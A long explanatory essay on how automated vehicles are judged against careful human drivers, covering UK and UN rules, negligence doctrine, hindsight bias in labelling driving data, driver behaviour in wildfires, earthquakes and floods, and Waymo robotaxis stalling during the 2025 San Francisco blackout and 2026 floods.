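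Britain has not yet adopted its principles. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, and the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026) expects the government to lay the final statement before Parliament in 2027. The draft sets no numerical target. The department argues that early deployments will be too small to show whether a vehicle has met one, a problem that individual crash records share.

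### The UN's global regulation

The international rules use almost the same words. In June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations approved the first global rules for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). They require automated driving to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, but only "as a general concept".

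The regulation approved by the forum is still a draft as of October 2026. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) sent it, provisionally numbered 185, to the countries that belong to the underlying agreement. Unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, it will count as adopted and take effect at the end of January 2027. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomes the rules as the start of a framework that will have to develop, and warns against treating them as definitive proof that the technology is safe.

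Much depends on the guidance that accompanies the standard. In May, the UK proposed that each manufacturer explain how it defines and applies the standard, and that both reference drivers and lists of behaviours be acceptable (*ADS guidance and interpretation document*, GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Another proposal on GlobalAutoRegs adds that no single approach should count as better than the others. Officials were still working through a revised version of the guidance in September, according to a session report on the same site.

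Flexibility in choosing a driver model makes sense while the available models are as weak as those in Regulation 157. But two manufacturers could assess the same cut-in with different models and reach opposite conclusions about whether a careful driver would have crashed. An approval authority would then have to examine the choice of model as closely as the car.

### Reasonable drivers and sudden emergencies

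William Widen, a law professor, and Philip Koopman, an engineer who specializes in the safety of automated vehicles, propose that courts hold a "computer driver" to the same duty of care as a human driver. The manufacturer would be responsible if the computer driver behaved in a way that would be negligent for a person. An injured pedestrian would have to show that a reasonable driver would have stopped, without having to find the fault in millions of lines of code or network weights, as she might in a product defect claim.

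The proposal prevents a company from answering a claim about one crash with statistics about its fleet. If an automated car hits a clearly visible pedestrian, the fleet's low crash rate doesn't excuse the crash, just as a clean 20-year record doesn't excuse a person who runs a red light. But a reasonable human is a modest standard for a machine with sensors on every side. A car might detect a pedestrian before any person could and still fail to brake, and that failure would not count against it if it were judged only by comparison with a human driver.

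Many American courts apply the sudden emergency doctrine to human drivers. Under this doctrine, a driver who faces an unexpected danger with little time to think is not negligent for making a choice that turns out badly, if a reasonable person might have made it under the same pressure. The driver must not have created the emergency. Someone who was speeding past parked vans generally can't rely on the doctrine when a child runs out, so the court has to look at the driving beforehand, which is a fixed starting point in NIEON.

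Critics say that the doctrine adds nothing, because jurors applying the ordinary test already consider what a reasonable person would have done in the circumstances, which include any emergency. They also worry that a separate instruction leads jurors to think drivers owe less care in an emergency. Several states have dropped the instruction. Colorado's Supreme Court did so in 2013 in *Bedor v. Johnson*, a case about a driver who lost control on an icy road. Defenders reply that jurors have time to consider every alternative and may need a reminder that the driver did not.

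The reason for leniency, that a person with one second to react may freeze or swerve the wrong way, applies poorly to a computer. A driving program that plans ten times a second can compare several paths in that time, and it doesn't panic. Its engineers also had months to think about hazards such as pedestrians behind parked vans, so a situation that is sudden for the car may have been foreseeable to them. They have a better excuse if nobody anticipated the hazard or no sensor could have detected it.

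Excusing a driver is also different from recommending what the driver did. Suppose a deer jumps out, and a startled driver swerves into an empty oncoming lane when braking in a straight line would have been safer. A court may reasonably find that she was not negligent. But if her clip enters a training set labelled as expert driving, behaviour cloning trains the model to reproduce the swerve. A finding of no fault is therefore not enough to show that a car should copy a driver's response.

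### Knowing how it ended

People who judge an emergency afterwards tend to think its outcome was easier to foresee than it was. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this hindsight bias in 1975. His participants read accounts of events with several possible outcomes, such as a nineteenth-century conflict between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He also told some groups how the event had supposedly ended, giving different groups different endings. These groups thought the ending they were given had been more likely than did people who had read only the account. The endings still influenced them when Fischhoff asked them to answer as if they didn't know.

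Outcome bias is a related error, in which people judge the quality of a decision by its result. In experiments that Jonathan Baron and John Hershey published in 1988, people read about choices made under uncertainty, including a doctor's decision to perform a risky operation. Although they knew everything the doctor knew, including the risk, they rated the doctor's thinking as better when the patient lived than when the patient died. Many did so even though they agreed that the outcome should not affect their judgement.

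Neither experiment involved driving, so they don't show how large the effect is when people grade road clips. But the conditions are similar. Waymo's raters can see what other road users went on to do, and a jury in a negligence case knows somebody was hurt. The annotators who timed responses in SHRP2 also knew that each clip contained a conflict. They may have marked the first sign of danger earlier than a driver could have recognized it, which would make the drivers look slower. If the same annotators mark new scenes equally early, much of that error cancels out in NIEON's predictions of when a driver would brake.

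An outcome can still be useful evidence when the reviewer lacks other information. Suppose that 5% of drivers passing a van are looking at their phones, and that they are ten times as likely to crash there as the rest. Among the drivers who crash, the share who were looking at their phones is

$$\frac{0.05\times10}{0.05\times10+0.95\times1}\approx0.34$$

A reviewer who can't see the driver's eyes is right to suspect more strongly, after a crash, that the driver was using a phone. Once a cabin camera has shown that the driver was watching the road, the crash is no longer evidence of phone use.

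A company that grades clips could reduce these biases by stopping the video before the outcome. The reviewer would write down what could go wrong and what the driver should do, and only then watch the rest. This would also make it easier to spot drivers who were merely lucky. The collection would need many clips in which nothing happens, because otherwise the reviewer would learn to expect trouble every time the video stops.

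### A modelled driver or recorded drivers

A well-tested model of an attentive human is a better standard than the recorded driver for judging whether a crash was avoidable. The recorded driver might have been distracted, lucky or unusually quick, and the log shows only one response. Evaluators can run a model on the same hazard at different speeds and distances, and anyone can inspect its assumptions. The evidence from Regulation 157 shows why testing matters, since its official model of a careful driver crashed in situations that ordinary drivers had survived.

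The same model would be a poor example to train on, because its delay represents human limits and a network that copied it would learn to respond late. At 50 km/h, a car travels nearly 9 metres during NIEON's minimum delay of 0.63 seconds. If a car can reliably identify a pedestrian in 0.2 seconds, it should respond without waiting any longer. The attentive human is more useful as a minimum standard, which a car can exceed by braking sooner or meet with a different manoeuvre that is equally safe.

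Recorded human drivers still show behaviour that the models lack, such as steering round hazards, waving others through and slowing down because a football has rolled into the street. *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* (Reddy, Nassif and colleagues, 2024) criticizes simulation tests for concentrating on collision avoidance and neglecting driving behaviour as a whole.

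The response models also apply only to hazards that develop in a known way. When the hazard is the car ahead, an analyst can say what the driver expects it to do and mark the moment when it does something else. When smoke drifts across a motorway or water covers the road, there may be no other road user to yield or brake, and the driver may have minutes to decide whether to go on, stop or turn back. Response time then matters less than how well the driver judges a danger that few drivers have met before.

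## What drivers do in fires, earthquakes and floods

Most of what researchers know about driving in disasters comes from later investigations, survivors' accounts and simulators, but recordings of real evacuations also exist. *Evaluating driving behavior patterns during wildfire evacuations in wildland-urban interface zones* (2023) used data from connected vehicles, which report their movements over a network, to study people leaving areas under mandatory evacuation orders. Such data can show where a car slowed down, but usually not whether the driver was looking at flames, a police officer or a queue of traffic.

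### The Camp Fire

In November 2018, the Camp Fire burned through Paradise and neighbouring communities in northern California. About 40,000 people had to leave and 85 died, according to PreventionWeb's *A case study of the camp fire*. Officials already had an evacuation plan based on earlier fires and training exercises.

Such a plan works best if the people in most danger can leave first. *WUI Fire Evacuation and Sheltering Considerations*, from the US standards institute NIST, explains why that was impossible in Paradise. Flying embers started 30 spot fires around the town before the main fire arrived, so everyone had to leave at once. The main fire then reached almost the whole eastern edge of the town, and conditions worsened quickly in the east, then in the centre and west.

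In a hypothetical evacuation, 40,000 people leave in 20,000 cars on roads that can carry a total of 4,000 cars an hour. The last car gets out after five hours. If fire closes half the lanes at the start, the evacuation takes ten hours, however well people drive.

*A Case Study of the Camp Fire* (Maranghides, Link and colleagues, 2023) identified 198 occasions when people assisted or rescued evacuees, involving at least 1,000 civilians. When flames or traffic blocked the way out, first responders improvised by sending people to empty car parks and cleared fields, where the fire would be less intense (*NIST Updates Critical Wildfire Evacuation and Sheltering Guidance*, 2025). NIST now advises towns to choose such refuges in advance. A driver who couldn't get out might therefore have done best to pull into an empty car park and wait, which is hard to learn from recordings of people trying to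 reach their destinations.

### Lahaina and Los Angeles

On 8 August 2023, high winds brought down power poles around Lahaina, on the Hawaiian island of Maui, and a fire spread through the town. *In deadly Maui fires, many had no warning and no way out* (Boone, Hollingsworth and colleagues, 2023), an Associated Press (AP) report, reconstructs the first hours. Fallen power lines and the fire had closed the only route south.

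Nate Baird and Courtney Stapleton realized something was wrong at 3:40 p.m., when their sons said they could smell s'mores. The family joined a line of cars leaving their neighbourhood. On the way south they reached a row of cones, where a crew working on fallen poles was waving everyone back towards Lahaina. They drove round the cones and reached a neighbouring town by 4:18.

Mike Cicchino also ignored a roadblock, but he and his wife ended up going over the sea wall to escape the flames, according to KSL TV's *Survivor stories*. According to the version of the AP report in Hawaii Tribune-Herald, *In deadly Maui fires, many had no warning and no way out* (2023), he had driven round two police cars and headed south. About a mile later he came to a line of cones, wondered whether something dangerous was ahead, and followed other cars onto Front Street, beside the ocean.

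The barriers were meant to keep people from driving over live power lines, according to Maui's police chief, who said officers never stopped anyone from leaving. But The Spokesman-Review, citing the official timeline, reported that for most of the day police and fire officials didn't know whether the lines were still live.

An investigation for Hawaii's attorney general later found that more than 60% of the 102 people who died had tried to flee, according to ABC News' *Hawaii wildfire victims made it just blocks before becoming trapped by flames* (2024). Those who tried got an average of 800 feet from home, which a car covers in half a minute at 30 km/h. Crashes, fallen poles, dead traffic signals and poor visibility had jammed the streets, and locked gates blocked some of the back roads. One couple died in their car after turning into a dead end.

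When fire reached Pacific Palisades in Los Angeles on 7 January 2025, thousands of residents left at about the same time and brought both main routes to a standstill (Haskell, 2026, *Chaotic evacuation, traffic control during Palisades Fire was a 'huge miss'*). Many got out and walked, and their abandoned cars became obstacles. The Los Angeles Times' *Palisades residents face traffic gridlock, panic as fire blazes through community* (2025) reports that bulldozers were pushing aside roughly 30 abandoned vehicles, while the BBC's *Fire department bulldozer heads down Sunset Boulevard* puts the number at nearly 200. The counts may cover different times or stretches of road.

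Blaming all those drivers would be unfair. *In the Palisades, an evacuation disaster was years in the making* describes how a police officer directed a couple west into the jam, where an emergency responder told everyone to leave their vehicles and head for the beach. People who waited for official instructions also lost time, because the first evacuation order came about 40 minutes after some of the nearest homes had caught fire, according to an AP analysis in HuffPost's *Homes Were Burning And Roads Already Jammed*.

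### Driving in smoke

In *The impact of wildfire smoke on traffic evacuation dynamics*, Rohaert, Berthiaume and colleagues (2025) had 37 people wear virtual-reality headsets and drive on a simulated rural highway with varying amounts of smoke. The participants first drove alone, which showed how fast they would go on an empty road, and then behind a convoy. In *Driving behaviour in smoke*, a student thesis comparing Sweden and New Zealand, Lundkvist and Larsson (2026) repeated the set-up with 89 people and found that they drove more slowly on the empty road as visibility fell.

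The stopping-distance formula supports slowing down in smoke. A driver who responds in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 7.6 metres per second squared can stop within 50 metres from 66 km/h. If she can see only 20 metres ahead, she can stop in time only from 34 km/h or less.

A driver crosses five kilometres of smoke in about four and a half minutes at 66 km/h and in nearly nine at 34 km/h. With a fire closing in, the slower driver spends about twice as long in danger, but the faster one may hit a stalled car she couldn't see and block the road for everyone behind her. The simulator studies can show how fast people drive in smoke, but not how fast they should, and the participants knew no real fire was coming.

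### Earthquakes on the expressway

An earthquake's two main kinds of wave are the P-wave, which travels faster, and the S-wave, which brings the strong shaking. A warning system detects the P-wave near the source and sends an alert before the S-wave reaches places further away.

Maruyama and Yamazaki (2004), in *Driving simulator experiment on the effect of early warning of seismic motion*, worked out how much warning a driver could have had in the 1995 Kobe earthquake. The nearest station would have detected the P-wave after 1.4 seconds, and issuing the alert would have taken another 4. The S-wave travels at about 3.51 kilometres per second, so at a distance of $D$ kilometres the warning time in seconds is

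$$\frac{D}{3.51}-1.4-4$$

Their simulated car, 39.5 kilometres from the epicentre, would have had 5.9 seconds of warning, which they rounded down to 5 to allow for starting up the broadcast. By the same calculation, drivers within about 19 kilometres would have had no warning.

Twelve students drove at 120 km/h in a simulator that shook the car with a record of the Kobe earthquake, scaled up to a peak ground acceleration of 6 metres per second squared. On the first drive they had no warning, and four strayed out of their lane and none braked during the strong shaking. On the second, a voice told them five seconds beforehand that an earthquake was coming and that they should slow down and stop on the hard shoulder. Many then held a much straighter course. Practice may explain some of the improvement, because everyone drove without the warning first.

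A further experiment avoided this problem by splitting 22 people into two groups of 11 and warning only one group. A large rock appeared 50 metres ahead during the worst of the shaking. Nine of the drivers without a warning hit it, compared with two of those with a warning. If the warning had made no difference, a result at least this favourable to it would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

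The warned drivers did better mainly because they had already slowed down. At 120 km/h, a car needs 73 metres to stop even if the driver brakes at 7.6 metres per second squared the instant the rock appears. A driver who has already slowed to 60 km/h can take 1.5 seconds to respond, brake equally hard and stop in 43 metres. As with Luo and colleagues' parked vans, the important part of the driving came before the obstacle was visible. Most of the participants were in their twenties. The message also contained both a warning and an instruction, so the experiment can't show which helped.

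After an earthquake in 2003, Japan's highway corporation sent questionnaires to expressway drivers. *Relationship between seismic intensity and drivers’ reaction in the 2003 Miyagiken-Oki earthquake* (Maruyama and Yamazaki, 2006) compares their answers with the strength of the shaking. Only 40% of drivers noticed the earthquake where the intensity was below 4 on Japan's 0-to-7 scale, compared with more than 80% where it was above 4. A driver who carries on at full speed may therefore not have noticed the earthquake.

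Jibiki, Ohara and colleagues (2015) surveyed people who were driving on expressways during the much larger earthquake of 2011 (*東日本大震災における高速道路走行中の運転者の行動に関する分析*). They found no cases of drifting into the next lane. They also found no drivers slamming on the brakes when a warning arrived, which researchers had feared in earlier studies. The simulator may have exaggerated the danger, or the respondents may have met weaker shaking than the simulator produced. The survey would also have missed any drivers who died on the road.

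### Stopping for the earthquake and fleeing the tsunami

In Japan, Akita Prefectural Police's *When we learned from emergency earthquake bulletin etc. while driving* advises drivers in an earthquake to turn on their hazard lights, slow gradually and stop on the left without braking or turning suddenly. They should then listen to the radio and act on what it reports. Anyone who has to leave the car on the road should switch off the engine, close the windows, leave the key and keep the doors unlocked, so that somebody else can move the car. Many drivers in Los Angeles left their cars without doing this. A firefighter there said that the cars blocking the way had no keys in them, and the Los Angeles Times quoted an appeal to drivers to leave their keys.

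Even an instruction to stop needs explaining. *An Analysis of Effects of behavioral norms cognition on the vehicle speed* (Matsumoto, Nakamura and colleagues, 2018) describes a simulator study in which some drivers received an expressway company's guidance before a simulated earthquake. Some people took a "stop" message to mean pulling over gently on the hard shoulder. Others tried to stop fast, whether or not they had a safe place to stop. Two drivers in the same lane who interpreted the message differently could easily collide.

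Near the coast, the right action can change within minutes from stopping the car to leaving for higher ground. Japan's government has generally recommended evacuating on foot, because cars cause traffic jams and fallen buildings can trap them. But *Driving simulator experiment on vehicular evacuation during tsunami* (Maruyama and Sakaki, 2017) notes that about 57% of evacuees in the 2011 tsunami went by car. Evacuating only on foot isn't realistic for an ageing population, so Maruyama and Sakaki tested how drivers might evacuate more safely.

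Maruyama and Sakaki built a virtual copy of Kamakura, a seaside city near Tokyo, and gave 31 people who didn't know the area five minutes between the tsunami warning and the water reaching the coast. With only a paper map, four out of ten reached high ground. With a navigation system and clear roads, all five did. Then Maruyama and Sakaki added a traffic jam on the recommended route. Six of eight people followed the navigation system into it, and the water caught five people there. One person got out to walk, and another escaped by ignoring the route.

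For the last eight people, the system switched to a map of the expected flooding after the warning. None got stuck in the jam, but only two drove to high ground and one got out to walk. Some of the others knew where the danger was but couldn't find a way out in time. These groups are very small, and the researchers deliberately put the jam on the recommended route. Still, a driver could drown following instructions that would have kept them safe on another day.

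Getting out of the car can make sense in a traffic jam because walking may be faster. In five minutes, someone walking at 5 km/h covers about 420 metres, while a car crawling at 3 km/h covers 250 metres. A car moving at 30 km/h covers 2.5 kilometres in the same time.

### Driving into floodwater

Official advice about floods is much simpler. The US National Weather Service uses the slogan "Turn Around Don't Drown" and warns that a foot of rushing water can carry away most cars.

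That sounds too little water to move a car, but a car is mostly a box of air. Take a 1,500-kilogram car, 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide. It floats once it has pushed aside 1.5 cubic metres of water, which takes a depth of

$$\frac{1.5}{4.5\times1.8}\approx0.19\text{ metres}$$

above the underside of the car. If the underside is 15 centimetres off the ground, the car floats in about 34 centimetres of water, or 13 inches, provided that not much has leaked in. It loses most of its grip before that. The water may also hide a hole where the road used to be, which neither a driver nor a camera can see.

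People still drive into floodwater, partly because they don't believe the warnings. In a survey that Drobot, Benight and Gruntfest published in 2007, residents of Denver and Austin who did not take flood warnings seriously were more likely to say they would drive through a flooded road, as were younger adults. Respondents were predicting their own behavior, and they might act differently if a flooded road lay between them and home.

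Experience can also mislead. Suppose that each crossing of a flooded dip carries a 1 in 500 chance of losing the car (an invented figure). After 50 crossings each, about 90% of drivers will never have lost a car. They will feel like experts in floods, and almost every recording will show a car crossing safely. If labellers grade those clips by outcome, they will teach the self-driving car to enter floodwater.

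### Labelling one drive out of Lahaina

The Baird family's escape would be even harder to grade. Suppose their car had recorded camera footage and the driver's control inputs, and a company found the clip while searching for driving near fires. A worker waves the car back, the driver swerves round a row of cones, and everyone in the car survives. A labeller would have to decide whether this is expert driving.

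The family's survival doesn't prove that they chose well. About 17,000 people survived the Lahaina fire and 102 died, so more than 99% lived, including people who made poor choices. The AP's reporters could also interview only survivors. If 20 cars had driven round barriers and the fire had caught two of them, killing everyone inside, reporters could have interviewed people only from the other 18. A car company might have the same gap in its records, because a car may burn before it uploads its log.

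The decision could also have been a bad one that turned out well by luck. Let $p$ be the chance that the family would die driving past the fallen power lines, and $q$ the chance that they would die if they turned back. Going on was safer only if $p$ was smaller than $q$. The death rate across the town was about 0.6%. If $q$ was that low, obeying the crew would have been safer even if the chance of death at the power lines was only 1%. If $q$ was 5% for people from the streets that were already burning, going on would have been safer at that same 1% risk. Nobody at the cones knew either number. Baird said afterwards that "nobody realized how little time we really had". Because of hindsight bias, a labeller who knows that the town burned down will find the choice much easier than he did.

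On nearly every other day, a driver who swerves round a work crew's cones endangers people to save a few minutes. Under Waymo's grading rules, the swerve would probably lose two points for legality. A neat turn back towards Lahaina could keep all ten, because the graded path lasts only five seconds and ends long before the fire arrives. If Waymo made an exception for fires, its labellers would have to decide how close the fire must be before a car may ignore a worker's signal.

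The cameras would also have missed much of what the family knew. The boys smelled the fire, and the family had just driven out of a neighbourhood that was starting to burn. Cicchino knew which direction the flames were coming from. Like a privileged expert in a simulator, a human driver in this position has information that the model doesn't receive. A model that receives only the scene at the barrier may learn that it can ignore cones, but most of the cones it encounters later will be protecting roadworks.

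A choice that saves one driver may trap others. Kim Cuevas-Reyes got her two children out of Lahaina by turning left against instructions and driving in the wrong lane past a line of cars. That can work for one driver, but if a hundred others follow, they fill the lane that fire engines need. Abandoning a car can also trap people. If a lane carries 1,000 cars an hour and an abandoned car blocks it for 30 minutes, 500 cars don't get through. Drivers make these choices individually, but a company installs the same model in its whole fleet, so a manoeuvre that works because few people try it may fail once every car has learned it.

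### Written rules and learned judgement

Writing official guidance into the car as rules could avoid the labelling problem. The earthquake experiments give some direct support for this, since people who heard a short instruction five seconds early mostly avoided the rock. A program would also carry out "stop" the same way every time, unlike the drivers Matsumoto and colleagues studied. A rule suits floods particularly well because turning round usually takes only a few minutes, while driving into the water can be fatal and looks safer in the recordings than it is.

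Following rules works less well when the guidance is late, wrong or out of date. In Kamakura, the navigation system sent people into the jam because it did not account for traffic. In Pacific Palisades, the evacuation order came after homes were already on fire. In Lahaina, drivers met barriers put up to protect them from power lines that may not have been live. A car that always obeyed official instructions could have taken its passengers back towards the fire. Better information would solve part of this problem. Maruyama and Sakaki conclude that drivers fleeing a tsunami need route guidance that accounts for traffic, and a rule-following car would need it too.

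The alternative is to trust that judgement learned from very wide experience will carry over to events outside the model's training data. The first responders in Paradise did something like this when they turned car parks into refuges, but they were trained for emergencies and could draw on each other's reports. Ordinary driving experience was often not enough in Kamakura, where six of the ten drivers without route guidance failed to reach high ground.

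The evidence for machines is mixed. Rowe and colleagues trained a model only on ordinary Japanese driving, and it came fairly close to the logged paths in Waymo's rare scenes. But those paths lasted five seconds, and an evacuation can take hours. The network trained on the LEAD expert did very badly in an unfamiliar simulated town.

A fair comparison would put both kinds of car through the same simulated disaster. Maruyama and Sakaki's Kamakura would be a reasonable place to start, with some roads that jam and some official routes that turn out to be wrong. The researchers would need to simulate thousands of cars at once, so that the cars' own choices caused the traffic jams.

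## Automated vehicles in blackouts, floods and fires

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Hundreds of Waymo's driverless taxis, all running the same software, faced the blackout at once. They crossed thousands of dark junctions, but many also stopped in the road, and some got in the way of an ambulance, fire crews and buses.

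### The San Francisco blackout

Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where everyone stops and then takes turns. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the blackout, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Sometimes, though, a car sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it should go, and waits for a reply. So many cars sent requests at once during the blackout that the replies came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

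The table combines three accounts. Waymo (2026) answered questions from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates paid rides in driverless cars. San Francisco replied in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026). Mass Transit (2026) reprinted a San Francisco Chronicle article on text messages the newspaper had obtained between Mayor Daniel Lurie and Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana.

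| Time (p.m.) | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first traffic lights go dark | Waymo |
| 2:20 | Firefighters reach the burning substation and find a Waymo car blocking traffic | SFMTA |
| About 5:00 | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal | Waymo |
| 5:14 | An ambulance sets out; a stopped Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes | SFMTA |
| 5:32 | Fire crews set out for a fire near Grant Avenue, where a Waymo car blocks one of them | SFMTA |
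| 5:46 | Lurie texts Mawakana that a car is keeping a fire engine from an active fire on Grant Avenue | Mass Transit |
| 5:55 | Waymo suspends its service | Waymo |
| 6:00 to 8:00 | Reports of problem cars reach their peak | SFMTA |
| 8:24 | Mawakana tells Lurie that all the reported locations are clear | Mass Transit |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that Waymo's system logged as needing outside help. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) mistakenly reports this figure as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. If every stop had been at a dark signal, the cars would have made roughly one stop for every four or five crossings. Waymo says the count includes cars held up by ordinary congestion or erratic drivers, so the true rate was lower.

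More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to retrieve the other cars, at least 63 by SFCTA's count. The 96% figure is only partly reassuring, because it would include a car that blocked a junction for half an hour and then drove away. Waymo treats the details of its stops as confidential, so the city can't check how long they lasted or where they happened.

City records contain 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, a Waymo car blocked a bus or other public transport vehicle, and one of these vehicles was delayed by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. SFMTA acknowledges that it kept these records to run city services, not to measure Waymo's effect on them.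 Emergency calls rose by about 40% that day, and most were unrelated to driverless cars.

Waymo says its cars had no notable problems with dark signals in the first few hours. The city reports that a car obstructed firefighters at 2:20 and that hotline calls began at about 3:00. Both accounts could be true, since a car can block a fire scene without being confused by a traffic light. But the trouble for emergency crews began well before the surge that Waymo describes.

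### How a safety check became a traffic jam

Remote assistance is practical because cars rarely all need help at the same time. Suppose that a company has 800 cars on the road, each car asks one question an hour, and the assistants can answer 40 questions a minute. (All the figures in this example are invented.) The cars ask about 13 questions a minute, so they hardly ever wait. Then the lights go out, and each moving car asks a question every 16 minutes. With all 800 cars moving, that would be 50 questions a minute, which is more than the assistants can answer. The queue grows until only 640 cars are still moving, because

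$$\frac{640}{16}=40$$

The other 160 are stopped in the road, and each waits four minutes for an answer. If the questions are also harder and take twice as long to answer, the assistants can answer only 20 a minute. The queue then grows to 480 cars, and the wait to 24 minutes. A company with three times the staff it needs on a normal day could still have most of its fleet stopped.

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, suspected something like this before Waymo gave its explanation. He suggests in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone would. He also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Answering requests in the order they arrive doesn't help if the car at the front of the jam is last in the queue.

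Fortune (2025) reports that Koopman called the blackout a failure of operational management, not of the cars' software. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller and hadn't adapted them as the fleet grew, which largely supports his view. At a city hearing in March 2026, a Waymo manager said the company "did not perform well in that regard", according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

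The blackout is therefore weak evidence about learning from human drivers. Waymo's system combines imitation with rewards and a separate layer of checks, and a car trained on flawless driving would have waited just as long if Waymo had programmed it to ask before proceeding. The failure was in the service as a whole, including the staffing, the hotline and the decision about when to stop taking passengers.

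Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so cars there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", as its product director told the hearing (Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, had argued the cars could have avoided the jams if Waymo had let them proceed without the extra check.

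Whether removing the check is safe depends on how often the assistants used to tell a car to wait, which Waymo's account of the blackout doesn't include. If they approved every request, the check only caused delay. If they stopped one car in 200 from pulling out in front of somebody, there would be 35 such cases in 7,000 crossings, assuming each crossing involved a request. The new instruction also has to allow for police officers directing traffic, as they did at some junctions that day, because a car that treats the junction as a four-way stop may ignore the officer's signals.

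Neither Waymo's filing nor the city's reply compares the cars with human drivers at the same junctions. The 42 incidents include only driverless cars, so they don't show how many human drivers failed to yield, crashed or blocked a fire engine. Waymo may be able to make the comparison, since its cars' sensors would have picked up the human drivers around them at thousands of crossings. It could count how many of those drivers stopped, took turns and got across without forcing anyone to brake. If most of them rolled through, as Tesla's figure for stop signs might suggest, a car that waited for its turn could have waited a long time.

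### Into the water in Texas, stuck in it in San Francisco

In May 2026, Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and updated their software after one had driven into a flooded road in San Antonio, Texas, according to TuttoTech's *Waymo sospende i robotaxi a San Francisco dopo numerosi blocchi* (2026). Another Waymo car then drove into a flooded street in Atlanta, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026).

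Waymo robotaxis stopped on San Francisco's streets on 18 November 2026, when more than two inches of rain fell on the city centre, nearly as much as it normally gets in the whole of November. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* describes one car blocking a flooded junction beside the Panhandle park and another disabled on Bayshore Boulevard. The mayor counted at least five stalled cars, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). One passenger sat at a flooded junction through half an hour of failed attempts to move the car before staff remotely moved it into the right-hand lane.

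Waymo paused its Bay Area service at about 11 a.m. and resumed it the next day. It had been following the forecast and had already reduced its fleet, but it still had cars on the road when the streets flooded. It isn't clear from the reports how many cars the water had disabled and how many had stopped because the software classified the road as impassable.

A company that corrects one of these mistakes can easily cause more of the other. Suppose that one in 20 patches of standing water is too deep to cross. The car recognizes 95% of the deep ones but also stops for 10% of the shallow ones. Out of 1,000 patches, it drives into two or three deep ones and stops for about 142. Of those stops,

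$$\frac{95}{95+47.5}\approx 67\%$$

are for water it could have crossed. Making the car more cautious would save it from the remaining deep patches, at the cost of many more unnecessary stops. (These figures are invented too.) Stopping also follows only half of the official advice for drivers, which is to turn round. A car that stays at the water's edge may protect its passenger while it blocks everyone else's way out.

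California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November and announced the ban on 17 November, the day before the flood, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The ban didn't cover ordinary streets. It came after three cars drove into a construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November and, the next day, a car tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic, The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports. Waymo said the construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries. It also restricted its freeway driving in other states.

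The construction-zone incidents test the driving itself more directly than the blackout does. Waymo had recalled its fleet in June over the same kind of mistake. According to its recall filing, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), the cars could enter closed zones by failing to recognize them or by "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". So a car might recognize the cones and still give them too little weight, which is a judgment about priorities like the ones drivers made at the barriers in Lahaina. The filing's wording doesn't show whether the software learned its priorities from recorded drivers, from rewards or from written rules.

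### Fires and earthquakes

Driverless cars have obstructed crews at several active fires, including the two on the day of the blackout. According to an earlier SFMTA legal filing, the CPUC already had evidence that driverless cars had driven over fire hoses and interfered with emergency scenes when it approved Waymo's paid driverless service in 2023. The Machine Record reported in *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic* that a Waymo car caught fire on 4 July 2026 after driving over fireworks.

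In these cases, the cars were near a fire that emergency crews could reach. None had to carry passengers out of a burning neighbourhood, which would require choosing a route with incomplete information. San Francisco's 2026 filing mentions earthquakes as something to plan for, because a large one could break gas mains, start fires and damage roads needed for evacuation, but it describes no driverless car in an earthquake.

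An earthquake could also cut the connection between the cars and their remote assistants. The December blackout affected mobile networks as well as traffic lights, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), which warns that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could block emergency crews in a disaster. Waymo would also need a way to get its new blackout instruction to the cars. Koopman, quoted by Cyprus Mail, thinks regulators should require a company that responds poorly to a blackout to prove it can handle an earthquake.

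### A remote expert on call

A remote assistant does much the same job as the expert in DAgger, who tells the learner what to do in situations the learner has got itself into. But the assistant has to answer while the car waits in the road, whereas a DAgger expert can answer days later. If a company kept the assistants' answers and trained on them, the assistants would become demonstrators, and their skill would affect how every car in the fleet drives.

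The public knows little about how often cars need remote help. Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies in February 2026, and all seven refused to say, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from his office. The report treats frequent requests as a sign that a car isn't very autonomous. They may be, but a company could also reduce requests by letting its cars guess. To interpret the figure, regulators would also need to know what the cars asked and how often the answers changed what the cars did.

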